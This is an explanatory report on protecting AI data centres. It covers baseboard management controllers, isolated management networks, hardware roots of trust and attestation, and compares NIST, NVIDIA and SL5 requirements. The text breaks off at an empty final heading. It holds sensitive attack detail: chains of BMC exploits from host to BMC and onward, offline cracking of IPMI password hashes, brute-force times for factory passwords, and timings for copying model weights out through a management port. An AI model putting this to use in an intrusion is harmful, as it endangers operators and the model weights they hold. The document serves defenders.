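# Isolated management networks and hardware roots of trust in AI data centres

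## Management controllers, management networks and hardware roots of trust

An AI data centre houses servers with accelerators, the processors (mostly graphics processing units, or GPUs) that train and run AI models. Administrators usually switch these machines on and off, update them and read their temperatures over a network. In a server, they do this through the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small always-on computer on the main circuit board. Network switches, storage appliances and power shelves also have management ports. The commands and readings that pass through these ports are called management traffic, as opposed to the users' work and data.

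BMCs, GPUs, network cards and storage controllers all run firmware, which is software that is stored in a component and runs before or beneath the operating system. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, ranks firmware tampering among the most significant threats to AI data centres. Firmware runs with high privileges and stays in place when someone wipes the disks and reinstalls the operating system.

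To protect this layer, an operator can keep management traffic off the production network, which carries users' jobs, training traffic, storage and outside connections. It can also require each component to prove that its firmware is genuine, through checks that start from a circuit software cannot change. Both measures matter most on servers that hold model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, because anyone who copies the weights has the model.

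### One power cycle, step by step

Suppose a GPU server stops responding in the middle of a training run. This is an ordinary event. Hardware in AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, according to Guo and Tomlinson, and one failed server can halt a run that takes weeks. The administrator cannot log in to the server in the usual way, because the login depends on the operating system that has hung. The way round it goes like this:

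1. The administrator logs in to a bastion, a hardened and closely monitored machine that is the only permitted entry to a restricted network, and from there reaches a management server. Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues (2024), in *High-Performance Computing Security*, give this as one route into the management systems of a supercomputer, and a virtual private network with its own login as another.
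2. The management server sends a request to the BMC's network address. On servers from the chipmaker NVIDIA this is a web request a few lines long, with a username, a password and the instruction "PowerCycle", as NVIDIA's *Redfish Commands for Compute Tray* sets out.
3. The request crosses the out-of-band management network, which connects management ports and stays apart from the production network. It goes through a small switch in the rack and arrives at the server's management port.
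4. The BMC checks the password and the account's role. NVIDIA provides three roles (Administrator, Operator and ReadOnly), so an operator can let monitoring staff read temperatures without letting them cut the power.
5. The BMC switches off the host, which is the server proper as distinct from its BMC, and switches it on again.
6. The host runs its boot firmware and loads the operating system. The administrator can watch this happen on a text console that the BMC relays.

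The command used in step 2 determines how the system shuts down and whether it restarts. A graceful shutdown lets the operating system close its services and stop cleanly, but a hung system may never do so. A forced power-off cuts the power immediately, and a power cycle does the same and then turns the power back on. NVIDIA also offers a "virtual A/C cycle", which imitates unplugging the power cord and plugging it back in.

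No step in the sequence needs a working operating system. If the operating system had been working, the administrator could have used in-band management, which means logging in over the server's ordinary network connection and typing a restart command.

### What a BMC can do

Temple University's *Board Management Controller*, from a course on high-performance computing, describes a BMC as essentially a mini-computer inside a server, which starts by itself as soon as the server has power. It therefore works even when the server is shut down, as CISA (2023), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, points out. The list of functions is long. For NVIDIA's DGX B300, a server with eight GPUs, NVIDIA's *Redfish APIs Support* documents most of what follows:

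- Power: turn the host on or off, restart it, cap how much electricity it draws.
- Console: show the host's text console to a remote administrator, including when no operating system is running. Some BMCs relay a graphical display as well.
- Boot media: present a disk image from elsewhere on the network as if somebody had put a disc in the drive, and change the order in which the host tries its boot devices.
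- Firmware updates: replace the firmware of the BMC itself, the host's boot firmware, the GPU tray, the power supplies and other parts. A sample inventory for the DGX B300 has 66 entries.
- Readings: report temperatures, power draw and fan speeds, and keep a log of hardware events.
- Settings: change the boot firmware's configuration and manage the BMC's own user accounts.

Someone with full rights on a BMC can do nearly everything that a person at the rack with a keyboard and a USB stick could do, which makes the BMC worth attacking. A server can have more than one such controller. NVIDIA's compute trays (servers built as slide-in shelves) have a second one, which the company calls the host management controller. It has its own firmware and is reset separately.

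Administrators communicate with BMCs through one of two protocols. The older is the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI). Its promoters, Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, NEC and Intel, announced in Intel's *Joint Message from the IPMI Promoters* (2020) that they planned no further updates. IPMI's successor is Redfish, which the standards body DMTF launched in 2015 and which carries out the same operations through web requests.

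DMTF's *Redfish Release 2025.4 Now Available* (2026) lists 28 updates to Redfish's data definitions, and the standard now covers GPUs, power equipment and cooling. But many machines apparently still ship with IPMI available, since NVIDIA recommends disabling it on any BMC where nobody needs it for remote management.

### The networks in a GPU cluster

A GPU server connects to several networks, and its management port is by far the slowest connection. NVIDIA's *Data Center Architecture*, part of a guide for cloud operators, describes a compute tray with four GB300-generation GPUs. The tray has four 800-gigabit-per-second links to GPUs in other racks, one 400-gigabit-per-second link for storage and outside traffic, and one 1-gigabit-per-second management port.

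The usual division appears in NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* page for the DGX GB200 SuperPOD, a reference design for whole clusters. It has five networks:

| Network | What it connects | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerator fabric within a rack (NVLink) | The 72 GPUs of one rack | Traffic between GPUs that work as a single unit |
| Accelerator fabric between racks (InfiniBand) | GPUs in different racks | Exchanges between GPUs during large jobs |
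| Storage | Servers and high-speed storage | Reading and writing of data |
| In-band | Management software, job scheduler, slower file storage, outside services | Software control of the cluster, users' logins, downloads from outside |
| Out-of-band | Management ports of servers, switches, storage and rack power units | Power, console, firmware and sensor traffic |

For protecting BMCs, the in-band network counts as part of the production network, although NVIDIA calls it a management network. The cluster's control software uses it, but so do ordinary users when they submit jobs or open their home directories, and it has a route to the outside world.

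By contrast, NVIDIA sees no case in which unprivileged users need direct access to the out-of-band network. This network is therefore easier to separate than most computer systems, because restricting it to administrators doesn't take anything away from the cluster's users.

The out-of-band network is slow, but it connects many devices. NVIDIA's cloud guide allows for up to 64 blocks of 1,152 GPUs each. At four GPUs per tray, that is 18,432 compute trays, each with a management port. The network also connects nine NVLink switch trays per rack, as well as the storage, Ethernet switches and power equipment.

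### NIST's four zones

NIST groups the same equipment by function. Guo and colleagues divided supercomputers into four zones in 2024, and Guo and Tomlinson applied the scheme to AI data centres in July 2026. The later document is still a draft, and its details may change following the comment period that closed on 25 September.

The computing zone holds the servers that prepare data, train models and run them. The data storage zone holds the training data and everything the jobs write. The outward-facing access zone is where users and administrators log in. In an AI data centre, it also contains the gateway that receives requests for a model's answers. The management zone holds the job scheduler and the systems that configure and monitor everything else. It has its own, stricter security rules, which Guo and colleagues can justify for the same reason as NVIDIA, that ordinary users don't need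 direct access to its servers.

Zones and networks do not match one to one. The scheduler is in the management zone, but in NVIDIA's design users send it jobs over the in-band network. BMCs sit on the motherboards of machines in the computing and storage zones, but their network connection runs to the management zone. A boundary between two zones therefore runs through every server, close to where users' code runs.

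### Three things people call an "air gap"

Operators and vendors use the phrase "air gap" for arrangements that differ a good deal in what they prevent.

Logical separation keeps networks apart by switch configuration while they share cables or switches. The US National Security Agency (NSA) calls this virtual segmentation in *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020) and considers it the cheaper and less secure choice. Management traffic may stray onto the production network, or a device there may capture it, so the NSA recommends strong encryption. It also warns that an intruder can cross between the two networks through a shared login or logging server, a flaw that designers often overlook.

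A physically separate management network has its own switches and cables. The NSA rates this design as the most secure, but also as expensive because it requires extra network devices, cabling and servers.

An air gap in the strict sense is the absence of any network connection, physical or logical. CISA's glossary of security terms (2020) requires that the systems have no physical connection and that any logical connection between them is not automated. Carrying files across by hand on a drive fits that definition, but power-cycling a server from a desk in another building does not. A management network with a bastion is therefore not air-gapped. Since the purpose of BMCs is remote control, an air-gapped management network would be useful only to staff on site.

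Product documents blur these distinctions. NVIDIA's *Network Fabrics* page for the newer DGX Rubin NVL8 describes the out-of-band network as a "physically and logically isolated" path, and the network has its own switches in the racks and its own uplinks. But NVIDIA also runs it as a VXLAN, a virtual network that travels inside the packets of another, and describes the storage, in-band and out-of-band networks as sharing a common physical network. The most likely reading is that the separation is physical at the rack and logical further up, but the text is too inconsistent to be sure.

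In the GB200 design, which is clearer on this point, the switches that serve the GPU servers, the storage and the out-of-band ports all connect to the same pair of larger switches. Both designs also announce routes for the out-of-band network to the customer's own network, so the customer's routers have a path towards the BMCs. Only access rules that the customer sets can keep an office laptop from reaching a BMC.

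On the DGX B300, an administrator can also set up an internal network link between the host and its own BMC, so that Redfish requests never leave the server. Separate switches and cables don't isolate this link, so it has to be restricted on the server itself.

Disconnecting a whole facility from the internet does not by itself isolate its management network. Guo and Tomlinson mention "physical air-gapping" as something data centres sometimes do to keep training data untainted and legally compliant, which has little to do with management ports. A research cluster with no internet connection may still have its BMCs on the same switches as its compute servers, within reach of any job that a user runs. A company that sells access to a model cannot disconnect from the internet, because it has to accept outside requests, but it can put its BMCs on a separate network.

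### Root of trust, secure boot and attestation

Network separation limits who can reach a BMC but does not show what the BMC is running. If someone altered the firmware before the server arrived, or while the server had a different user, the BMC can still respond to commands as usual, even on a completely separate network.

If software checks firmware, something else must check that software, so the chain of checks needs a starting point. A hardware root of trust, a tamper-resistant circuit whose code and keys software cannot change, provides that starting point. Guo and Tomlinson give the Trusted Platform Module, a security chip common in servers and PCs, as an example. A root of trust by itself establishes nothing about the rest of the machine, but every later check depends on it, and the operator has to trust the manufacturer to have made it correctly.

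The DGX B300 has one external root of trust for its BMC and another for the host's boot firmware. Both appear on NVIDIA's list of parts that an administrator can update, so presumably only a small core inside each chip is unchangeable and the rest is ordinary, replaceable firmware.

Secure boot prevents a machine from running firmware or software that lacks a valid signature. A valid signature shows that the code came from someone who holds the signing key and has not been changed since it was signed. It does not show that the code is free of flaws, so a signature check alone would let a machine run an old release with a serious vulnerability. The DGX B300 normally installs firmware only if it is newer than the current version, but administrators can override this with a "force update" setting. Secure boot also performs its check inside the machine and does not report the result to any other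 machine.

Attestation lets an operator spot the outdated release that secure boot let through. It builds on measured boot, which records a cryptographic hash of each piece of code before the code runs. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the code changes. The component then sends the recorded hashes to another machine in a report signed with its own key. That machine compares them with reference values, which are the maker's published hashes of genuine firmware. The signature establishes which component sent the report, and a match establishes exactly which code it started, down to the version.

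However, attestation does not block anything. Somebody has to decide what happens to a server that fails, such as giving it no jobs until a technician has looked at it. The attestation report also covers only what the component loaded when it started. Power-cycling the host, as in the example above, does not refresh the BMC's report, because the BMC stays on throughout and has a separate reset command.

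Isolating the management network and attesting firmware each protect against attacks that the other does not stop. A thief with an administrator's password and a route to the BMCs could switch off all the servers even if every controller passed attestation with the maker's latest firmware, because genuine firmware accepts commands from anyone with a valid password. Only limits on who can reach the BMCs help in that case. If a supplier's employee altered a batch of BMCs before delivery, even a flawless management network would not change what they were running, but comparing their firmware with the reference values should reveal the alteration.

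In joint guidance published in June 2023, the NSA and CISA advise operators to put baseboard management controller (BMC) connections on a separate virtual network and to monitor the integrity of BMC firmware. The guidance covers servers in general, and the separation it recommends is logical, which costs less than physical separation. When it was published, Neal Ziring, technical director of the NSA's cybersecurity directorate, said that operators frequently overlook defences for these controllers.

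## Why management controllers are attacked and what an intruder gains

Criminals have used BMCs to get into servers since at least 2018. Security researchers have known since 2013 that IPMI, the older of the two management protocols, has a weak login, and two measurements from 2026 show that tens of thousands of controllers on the public internet still use the protocol. None of the attacks described below involved an AI company's model weights. The concern about AI data centres is inferred from attacks on ordinary servers, a good deal of laboratory work, and what is known about how AI clusters are built.

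### Attacks on real servers

In an early wave of attacks, criminals looked for Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) servers whose BMC login page was open to the internet, guessed the administrator's password and encrypted the servers' files. iTnews, in *HPE servers targeted by ransomware criminals*, counted 5,040 systems with that page exposed and reported that the criminals demanded two bitcoin.

In 2021, the security company Amnpardaz found iLOBleed, a malicious implant in the firmware of HPE's iLO 4 controller. HD Moore, co-founder of the network-scanning company runZero, says in his 2026 Black Hat talk *Lights Out* that the implant had been in place since about 2020 and could wipe the server's disks on command. Reinstalling the operating system did not remove it, and neither did upgrading the firmware, because the implant only simulated the upgrade. A controller reports its own firmware version,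 so an administrator had little reason to doubt that the upgrade had worked.

The third case concerns MegaRAC, BMC firmware that American Megatrends (AMI) supplies to many server makers. A flaw in its Redfish interface let anyone who could reach the controller skip the login. On 25 June 2025, it became the first BMC flaw in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. The listing means that somebody had used the flaw, but it does not show how many servers they reached or who owned them. The firmware-security company Eclypsium, which had found the flaw, had no proof that any particular group or country was the attacker. Switching from IPMI to Redfish therefore does not by itself make a BMC safe.

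### From the controller to the server and back

Intruders mostly want access to a BMC as a way into the host. NVIDIA's security researchers tested how far an intruder could get through AMI firmware that is common in data centres, working from a firmware image without source code. They presented the work in 2023. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities and nine working exploits.

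One flaw in the login code allowed an attacker to run code on the BMC without logging in. The firmware also stored the keys to its encrypted passwords next to the passwords, so the team could recover the password for every account. It lacked the protections against memory attacks that most modern systems have.

From the BMC, the researchers then got command access to the host's operating system without an account on it. The BMC could also write directly to the chip that stores the host's boot firmware and its settings, which let them switch off secure boot. Secure boot alone would therefore not have protected the host from someone who controlled the BMC. The study covers only one product, though many manufacturers used it, and AMI has since patched the flaws.

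An attacker can also move from a host to its BMC. *The Unbearable Lightness of BMC*, a 2018 white paper from Black Hat, found that in most deployments an attacker with administrator rights on a host could take over its BMC, even a fully patched one, without a BMC password. The attacker then had a foothold on the management network.

In the OpenBMC firmware that Moore examined, the baseboard management controller (BMC) treats every request on its internal channel to the host as coming from an administrator. An intruder who can send requests on that channel therefore has administrator access to the BMC. HPE's iLO has a similar automatic login, which HPE ships as a feature.

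This matters a lot to companies that rent out whole servers, because the customer has administrator rights on the host. Tom's Hardware reported in *Supermicro Servers Can Be Easily Backdoored After All* that Eclypsium's researchers rented such a server from IBM, altered the firmware of one of its controllers and returned the machine to IBM for other customers to use. Moore notes that such companies now disable the internal channel.

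Together, the two directions give an intruder a path from one host to its BMC, across the management network to a second BMC, and into a second host. This path works even if neither BMC is visible from the internet.

### How many controllers strangers can reach

When someone starts an IPMI 2.0 login, the controller replies with a code computed from the account's password, before they have proved that they know the password. Whoever receives the code can test password guesses against it on their own computers. These guesses never reach the controller, so it records no failed logins and cannot lock the account. Thirteen years of firmware updates have not removed the reply because the IPMI specification requires it.

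Moore's team set out to measure how common this still is. They began with 170,869 internet addresses that Shodan, a search engine for connected devices, associated with 79 kinds of management equipment. Their scanner tried 63 network ports at each address and identified the device from its responses. Of these addresses, 126,151 answered:

- 83,659 were BMCs.
- 27,796 were decoys, which security researchers set up to attract and watch attackers.
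- The rest were mainly devices the scanner could not classify and serial console servers, which give remote access to the text consoles of other equipment.

IPMI responded at 40,634 addresses, and 59.4% of those sent the password-derived code to anyone who requested it. Another 7,614 accepted a login with no username, and 697 opened a session with no password. Moore cites a 2013 academic census that found about 100,000 exposed controllers. The methods differ, but the number of exposed controllers has apparently not fallen much.

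Moore also scanned an anonymised sample of devices on the internal corporate networks of runZero's customers. The comparison with internet devices uses a second set of internet figures, which has a slightly lower total but more devices answering IPMI. Kerner (2026), in *Out of band, out of mind*, describes an internet scan that combined the Shodan search with IPMI probes of the whole IPv4 address range. This method may explain the extra IPMI devices, but not the lower total.

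| | Public internet | Internal networks |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 125,430 | 130,448 |
| BMCs | 82,455 | 130,430 |
| Answered IPMI | 50,945 | 72,996 |
| Gave out a password-derived code | 23,288 | 61,817 |
| Open to takeover without a password, counting only flaws known before | 2,481 (2.0%) | 10,776 (8.3%) |
| The same, with the flaws Moore's team found | 28,785 (22.9%) | 38,119 (29.2%) |

Internal networks look worse on every row. The difference is large for the password codes, since about 85% of the internal devices that answered IPMI gave one out. The difference in the last row is less clear because the internet total includes decoys and the internal sample has none. If about 27,800 of the 125,430 internet devices are decoys, the rate among real internet devices rises from 22.9% to about 29%, the same as the internal rate.

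Moore also warns of strong survivor bias in the internet figures. Presumably attackers have already broken into many of the easiest machines there, and their owners have since repaired or disconnected them.

The percentages also depend on what counts as an easy takeover. Moore's companion *Lights Out* talk at the DEF CON conference counts takeovers through default and weak passwords, and gives a rise from 12% to 30% on internal networks and from 8% to 21% on the internet.

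Unchanged passwords are a separate problem from unpatched firmware. Moore's team found 694 HPE controllers in service at 84 organisations that still had the password from the factory label. Only six were on the public internet. Of the 694, 269 ran the last firmware that HPE released for the iLO 4, so their owners had kept up with the patches but never changed the password.

### Lava's count, and what it does not include

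The data-centre security company Lava did a separate count on 6 May 2026 and published it in July. It found 36,872 controllers answering IPMI from the public internet, of which 24,650 (66.9%) gave out the password-derived code. This result is close to Moore's, so the two scans support each other, but both started from Shodan and so probably miss whatever Shodan misses.

Lava judged that about a third of the password hashes it captured could be cracked with public word lists or predictable factory passwords, according to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026). At 2,340 addresses, a named account such as "ADMIN" or "root" had a password from a public list.

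Factory passwords can be weak even when each machine has a different one. Supermicro, whose servers are common in GPU clusters, uses ten random capital letters, or about 141 trillion possibilities. Lava estimates that eight GPUs could try them all in an hour. HPE's factory passwords are shorter, and a laboratory server with eight GPUs tried every possibility in 32 seconds.

Lava recovered the factory passwords of two current Supermicro servers at an American company that rents out GPUs. It did not log in, and the company closed the exposure after Lava reported it. Supermicro told Lava that it would review its default passwords for future hardware.

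Lava has much less to report about controllers that attackers have actually taken over. One HPE iLO 4 login page carried a ransom note, so somebody had been able to edit the page, but nobody has confirmed that the server's data was encrypted. Lava's chief technology officer, Yakir Kadkoda, says that intruders on a BMC can stay hidden from almost any security tool and remain after the system is rebuilt. iLOBleed is an example of this.

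Some coverage claims more than the data support. Plumb (2026), in *A 13-year-old flaw is exposing tens of thousands of data center management*, writes that attackers are gaining footholds in data centres through these controllers. BTW Media is more careful. It notes that a public address is not the same as a server, that a leaked code is not a password, and that Lava's scan contains no evidence of break-ins at the responding machines.

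### What internet scans say about an AI site

Many BMCs end up on the internet by accident. Kerner explains that servers often ship with one network port that the host and the BMC share. If the BMC's settings reset, it can request an address on whatever network the cable connects to, including a public one. A well-run site that gives each BMC its own port on a separate network would not appear in either scan, however many flaws its controllers had.

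Large operators take such precautions. The internet-services company Cloudflare checked its firmware with its manufacturers and patched the affected machines in response to an earlier set of BMC flaws. It says separating its networks is standard practice in its data centres.

The exposed systems do include some expensive AI servers. Kerner reports that some of the devices Moore found carry a million dollars of GPU hardware and have a web login with no password. Lava's GPU rental company is another example. Neither scan shows how common such exposure is among AI clusters.

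The internal figures are more relevant to an AI company because they measure what an intruder would find after getting past the outer defences. But they come from a scanning company's corporate customers, and a new cluster with one model of server may be much better or much worse than their average.

### Flaws found with language models

Most of the jump in Moore's takeover rates, from 2.0% to 22.9% on the internet, comes from flaws that nobody had published before 2026. His team found them with the help of language models. The team collected 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, unpacked them and converted the machine code back into readable code. The models analysed this code and recorded possible flaws, which they also tried to refute in the same pass. Most leads failed. The team tested surviving leads in emulators and, where it could, on real hardware.

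The result was 123 confirmed findings across 31 vendors. Nine findings were critical and 14 were high in severity. The models processed 38 billion tokens, or fragments of text, between 1 July and 2 August 2026, and nearly all of this was text they had already read. Writing exploits used 6% of the tokens, and measuring how widespread the flaws were used half.

Moore's team also gave eight models the same piece of HPE firmware, in which it was tracking 12 issues. Six appeared in all eight models' reports, but two appeared in only one. The team therefore ran several models on the same file and used their agreement to filter out noise.

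Most of the 123 findings are useful only to someone who already has a valid login, but four chains of flaws, in firmware from three vendors, give administrator rights to an attacker with no login. The hardware tests covered nine servers from two vendors, so for most makes the findings rest on reading the firmware or running parts of it in an emulator. Despite these limits, anyone with access to similar models could repeat the work, including people who would not report what they found.

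The affected products include controllers from Supermicro, HPE, Dell and Fujitsu. runZero is holding back the technical details of individual flaws until the vendors have had time to respond.

On 15 September 2026, *Lights Out* (todb, 2026), a runZero blog post with the same title as Moore's talks, disclosed critical flaws in OpenBMC's handling of IPMI. They let an attacker bypass the login and gain higher privileges. Moore's slides describe two OpenBMC flaws that fit this description. In one, the controller could check a login against a built-in default value instead of the account's password. In the other, it could reassign an open session to a different user.

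OpenBMC is open-source firmware, and Moore says that Supermicro, Dell, NVIDIA and the largest cloud companies all use it in some form. That makes it more important to AI clusters than the older HPE controllers in the scans, though each company modifies the code, so its version may not have every flaw.

Other 2026 disclosures show the same kinds of failure:

- In Cisco's management controller, an attacker without a login could change any user's password, including an administrator's. runZero's *Latest Cisco Integrated Management Controller vulnerabilities* gives its severity as 9.8 out of 10.
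- In a version of OpenBMC on IBM's Power servers, accounts limited to reading could make themselves administrators, according to IBM's *This Power System update is being released to address CVE-2026-7868*. An operator who had given monitoring staff a read-only role, as a precaution, would have given them everything.

### Why an AI cluster raises the stakes

AI clusters contain large numbers of nearly identical machines. If the 18,432 compute trays in NVIDIA's largest cloud layout all have the same BMC and firmware, an exploit that works on one should work on the rest. Setup mistakes also repeat across machines. Of the 694 HPE controllers with factory passwords, 490 were in blade servers, which administrators set up through a shared enclosure rather than one at a time.

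Operators manage thousands of servers through central software that is authorized to command every BMC. An intruder who takes over that software can command the BMCs without attacking any of them.

NVIDIA sells such a system for servers without a pre-installed operating system, and in September 2026 the company disclosed 14 flaws in it. Security NEXT's *「NVIDIA Infrastructure Controller」に複数の脆弱性* (2026) reports that the worst, rated 9.8, was a login credential written into the software. Version 2.0 fixes all 14.

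Ironic, the open-source equivalent from the OpenStack project, had a narrower flaw. *OSSA-2026-025* (2026) describes how a user with permission to set up a server could send arbitrary commands to that server's BMC.

The equipment that administrators use in emergencies also concentrates access. *Compromising the Out-of-Band Management Plane* (Cerne, November 2026) disclosed a flaw in a console server made by Opengear. An attacker with no login could take complete control of the server and reach every device attached to its serial ports. Cerne tested the attack on a laboratory unit, and Opengear has released a fix.

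Reinstalling the operating system leaves the BMC's firmware and accounts in place, so an intruder could remain in a cluster through several clean-ups and, in a rental business, several customers. Security software on the host would be unlikely to detect the intruder because, as Eclypsium explains, BMC firmware runs outside the operating system's control.

An intruder could sabotage a training run by cutting power to a few hundred servers, but the operator would notice at once and could restart from the last saved copy of the model.

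Sabotage that only slows a server would be harder to spot. In firmware from six vendors, Moore found commands that limit the processor's power and slow the memory, registered for ordinary users, not just administrators. He did not establish that every device accepts them from such users. In a job where GPUs exchange results at each step, one slow server can hold up the others. Since hardware failures are routine, an operator might spend weeks replacing parts before suspecting an intruder.

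### Copying a model through a management port

An intruder on a BMC might be able to steal weights by reading the host's memory, which some BMCs can access directly. In 2019, researchers used this access on the iLO 4 to recover encryption keys from a server that the NotPetya malware had locked. Moore describes such access as difficult on the newer chips in many current servers, and his own work on it as unfinished. It would probably be easier to take over the host, as NVIDIA's researchers did, and read the weights as the host would.

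The intruder then has to send the weights out of the data centre. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A management port that carries 1 gigabit per second would need 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, to transfer it. At two bytes per parameter, the time doubles.

This assumes the full rate throughout, which is optimistic for the thief. BMCs often have modest 32-bit processors, and the internal link from the host to the BMC may be slower than the port. The time grows in proportion:

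| Sustained rate | Time to copy 1 terabyte |
|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days |

A thief could also split the model across several servers. Ten ports at the full rate would transfer it in about 13 minutes, if the switches and the outside connection could carry the traffic.

The 400-gigabit-per-second production link on the same compute tray is far faster and could carry the terabyte in 20 seconds. A thief would prefer the management port mainly where the operator monitors outgoing production traffic but not management traffic. A BMC normally sends small amounts of data, such as temperatures, power readings and console text, so a terabyte leaving one should be obvious to anyone who measures the volume.

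Moore's summary of the evidence for exploitation lists the MegaRAC flaw and iLOBleed but no theft of model weights, and none of the other attacks described here included one. This is only mildly reassuring, because few operators monitor their BMCs closely enough to notice such a theft, and a company that did notice might not disclose it. The individual steps have worked on real hardware, but it is unknown how often anyone has tried the whole sequence against an AI developer.

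## What standards and large buyers require

A private company that builds an AI data centre in the United States can mostly decide how strictly to isolate its management network. NIST's guidance is voluntary for private companies, and the most demanding standard described here is a preliminary draft from a non-profit group. Customers can go further by writing requirements into a contract. The operator still has to choose what to aim for, based mainly on which attackers it expects.

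### RAND's five security levels

The research organisation RAND defined five security levels in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes the attacker that a system should probably be able to stop:

1. Amateurs.
2. Professionals who take easy opportunities.
3. Criminal syndicates and insiders.
4. Routine operations by the leading hacking institutions, most of which belong to states.
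5. The top-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares a level 5 attack to the work of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, years to spend on the attack, and a budget of up to $1 billion.

A level is an outcome, so no single product provides it. A well-built management network is only part of reaching it. The criminals who guessed passwords on exposed HPE servers in 2018 would have failed against a level 2 site, but the makers of the iLOBleed implant were clearly more skilled.

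Attackers can also gain abilities that only higher-level attackers used to have, for example by using language models to search firmware for flaws, as Moore's team did.

### The documents side by side

Five documents bear most directly on management networks and roots of trust in AI data centres:

- **SP 800-239** is the NIST draft on AI data centres by Guo and Tomlinson. NIST did not appear to have issued a final version by early December 2026.
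- **SP 800-234** is NIST's security overlay for supercomputers. An overlay takes a general list of security controls and adds guidance for one kind of system. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay*, published the draft, and the final edition by Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) followed in May 2026.
- **NVIDIA's requirements for AI clouds** include a page of numbered security rules, NVIDIA's *Security and Identity Management*.
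- **The SL5 Standard**, version 0.1, is Thiergart and colleagues' proposal for reaching RAND's fifth level.
- **The gap analysis** is the Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), in which a think tank compares existing standards with the needs of AI training sites.

| Document | Management isolation | Roots of trust | Whom it binds | How operators show compliance |
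|---|---|---|---|---|
| SP 800-239, draft (Guo and Tomlinson) | Describes BMCs on out-of-band networks, sets no rule | Favours them, without listing components | Voluntary for private companies | No scheme |
| SP 800-234 (Guo and colleagues, draft wording) | Bastion or gateway, with administrators' paths apart from users' paths | No specific rule | Written for federal systems, voluntary for others | Security assessment |
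| AI cloud requirements (NVIDIA) | Dedicated network, physical or logical, behind a bastion | TPM 2.0 and secure boot on all platforms | Presumably NVIDIA's cloud partners, by contract | SOC 2 audit report |
| SL5 Standard 0.1 (Thiergart and colleagues) | Air gap around the whole network, no rule on management ports | One in each accelerator that handles protected weights | Nobody | Self-certification |
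| Gap analysis (Foundation for American Innovation) | Isolate the management network and rank it as the most privileged tier | No specific rule, but vet firmware suppliers | Nobody | No scheme |

### How far apart the networks must be

NVIDIA's rule on BMCs, SEC12, is the most specific of these. It requires a dedicated, restricted network for out-of-band management. The network may have its own switches, or it may share switches with other networks and be separated from them by a VLAN or VRF. A VLAN divides one switch into several virtual networks, and VRF gives one router several separate routing tables. The provider must block direct access from the public internet and general corporate networks, and administrators may enter only through a bastion.

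A site can meet SEC12 with logical separation, which the NSA considers weaker than physical separation. However, SEC12 prohibits a direct route from an office laptop to a BMC, even if the BMC has a strong password, whereas NVIDIA's reference designs leave it to the customer to restrict such routes.

The 2025 draft of SP 800-234 (Guo et al.) also accepts logical separation, but its rules apply to the management zone as a whole. It calls for an approved path into that zone, such as a bastion. Administrators' paths should not overlap with users' paths, and separate networks or VLANs would be enough to keep them apart.

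The draft limits the zone to system administrators, keeps out unprivileged users' software, and gives the zone's logs priority over those of every other zone. The final edition has the same baseline and the same number of tailored controls (60), although the wording of individual controls may have changed.

The draft has no rule on BMCs. Because a BMC sits inside a server in the computing zone, an operator could count it as part of that zone and leave it on a network that users can reach, while still following every rule for the management zone. SP 800-239 describes BMCs as connected to the management zone. An operator that adopts the overlay should state in its own policy that BMCs connect to that zone.

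The two sets of rules also differ on encryption. NVIDIA requires encryption and mutual authentication, in which both ends prove their identity, for all network traffic. Guo and colleagues accept that encrypting traffic inside a supercomputer may be impractical for performance reasons, and suggest private networks with no outside routes instead. The performance concern hardly applies to management traffic, which is so small in volume. An operator could reasonably follow Guo and colleagues' overlay for training traffic and NVIDIA's rule for management traffic.

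SP 800-239 has no rule on how to separate a management network, but Guo and Tomlinson warn that firewalls and virtual private networks often fail against insiders, stolen passwords and supply-chain attacks. They recommend zero trust, an approach in which every user and device must prove its identity and its rights for each request, whatever network it is on. Under this approach, access to the management network should not be enough to command a BMC.

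The design-stage list in RAND's more general guidance, *Baseline Security Controls*, includes network segmentation and firewalls but has no control for BMCs.

STIG Viewer's *IBM Hardware Management Console (HMC) Security Technical Implementation Guide* (2024) reproduces a US Defense Information Systems Agency rule for a product outside the AI field, the console that controls certain IBM servers. Administrators must manage the console over an out-of-band network or a direct connection, so that they can close all its management ports on the production network. The rule is stricter than SEC12, which allows for management ports that stay open on the production side.

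### Which components need a root of trust

NVIDIA's SEC22 requires all platforms to support a hardware root of trust, specifically TPM 2.0, the current generation of the Trusted Platform Module. It also requires secure boot under UEFI, the usual standard for a host's boot firmware. Both protect the host, but SEC22 does not name the BMC, the GPUs or the network cards. It also does not require attestation, so nobody has to check the record a TPM can keep of which code a server started.

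This protection also depends on the BMC. The NSA warned in 2023 that attackers can use a BMC to disable both the TPM and secure boot, so a cloud provider that meets SEC22 could still lose both if it isolates its BMCs badly.

NVIDIA's rule for cleaning a server between customers, SEC21, has a similar gap. The provider must erase the drives, wipe the memory, and reset the TPM and the host's boot firmware, but the rule doesn't cover the BMC's firmware. Eclypsium's test on a rented server showed why it should. A customer that rents whole servers should ask the provider to include the BMC.

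Guo and Tomlinson favour hardware roots of trust as the basis for checking software before it runs. They consider this approach effective against attacks on the host's boot firmware, which become feasible when someone rents a whole server or takes over its BMC. But they do not say which components should have a root of trust, so a buyer cannot turn their recommendation directly into a specification.

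The draft of SP 800-234 is weaker here. It includes a general control on the integrity of system firmware but omits two controls from NIST's full catalogue, SP 800-53, that cover verifying the boot process and protecting boot firmware. The SL5 Standard applies both omitted controls to accelerators. For other components it refers to existing government frameworks, so it does not itself require a root of trust in the BMC either.

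### How the SL5 Standard protects weights

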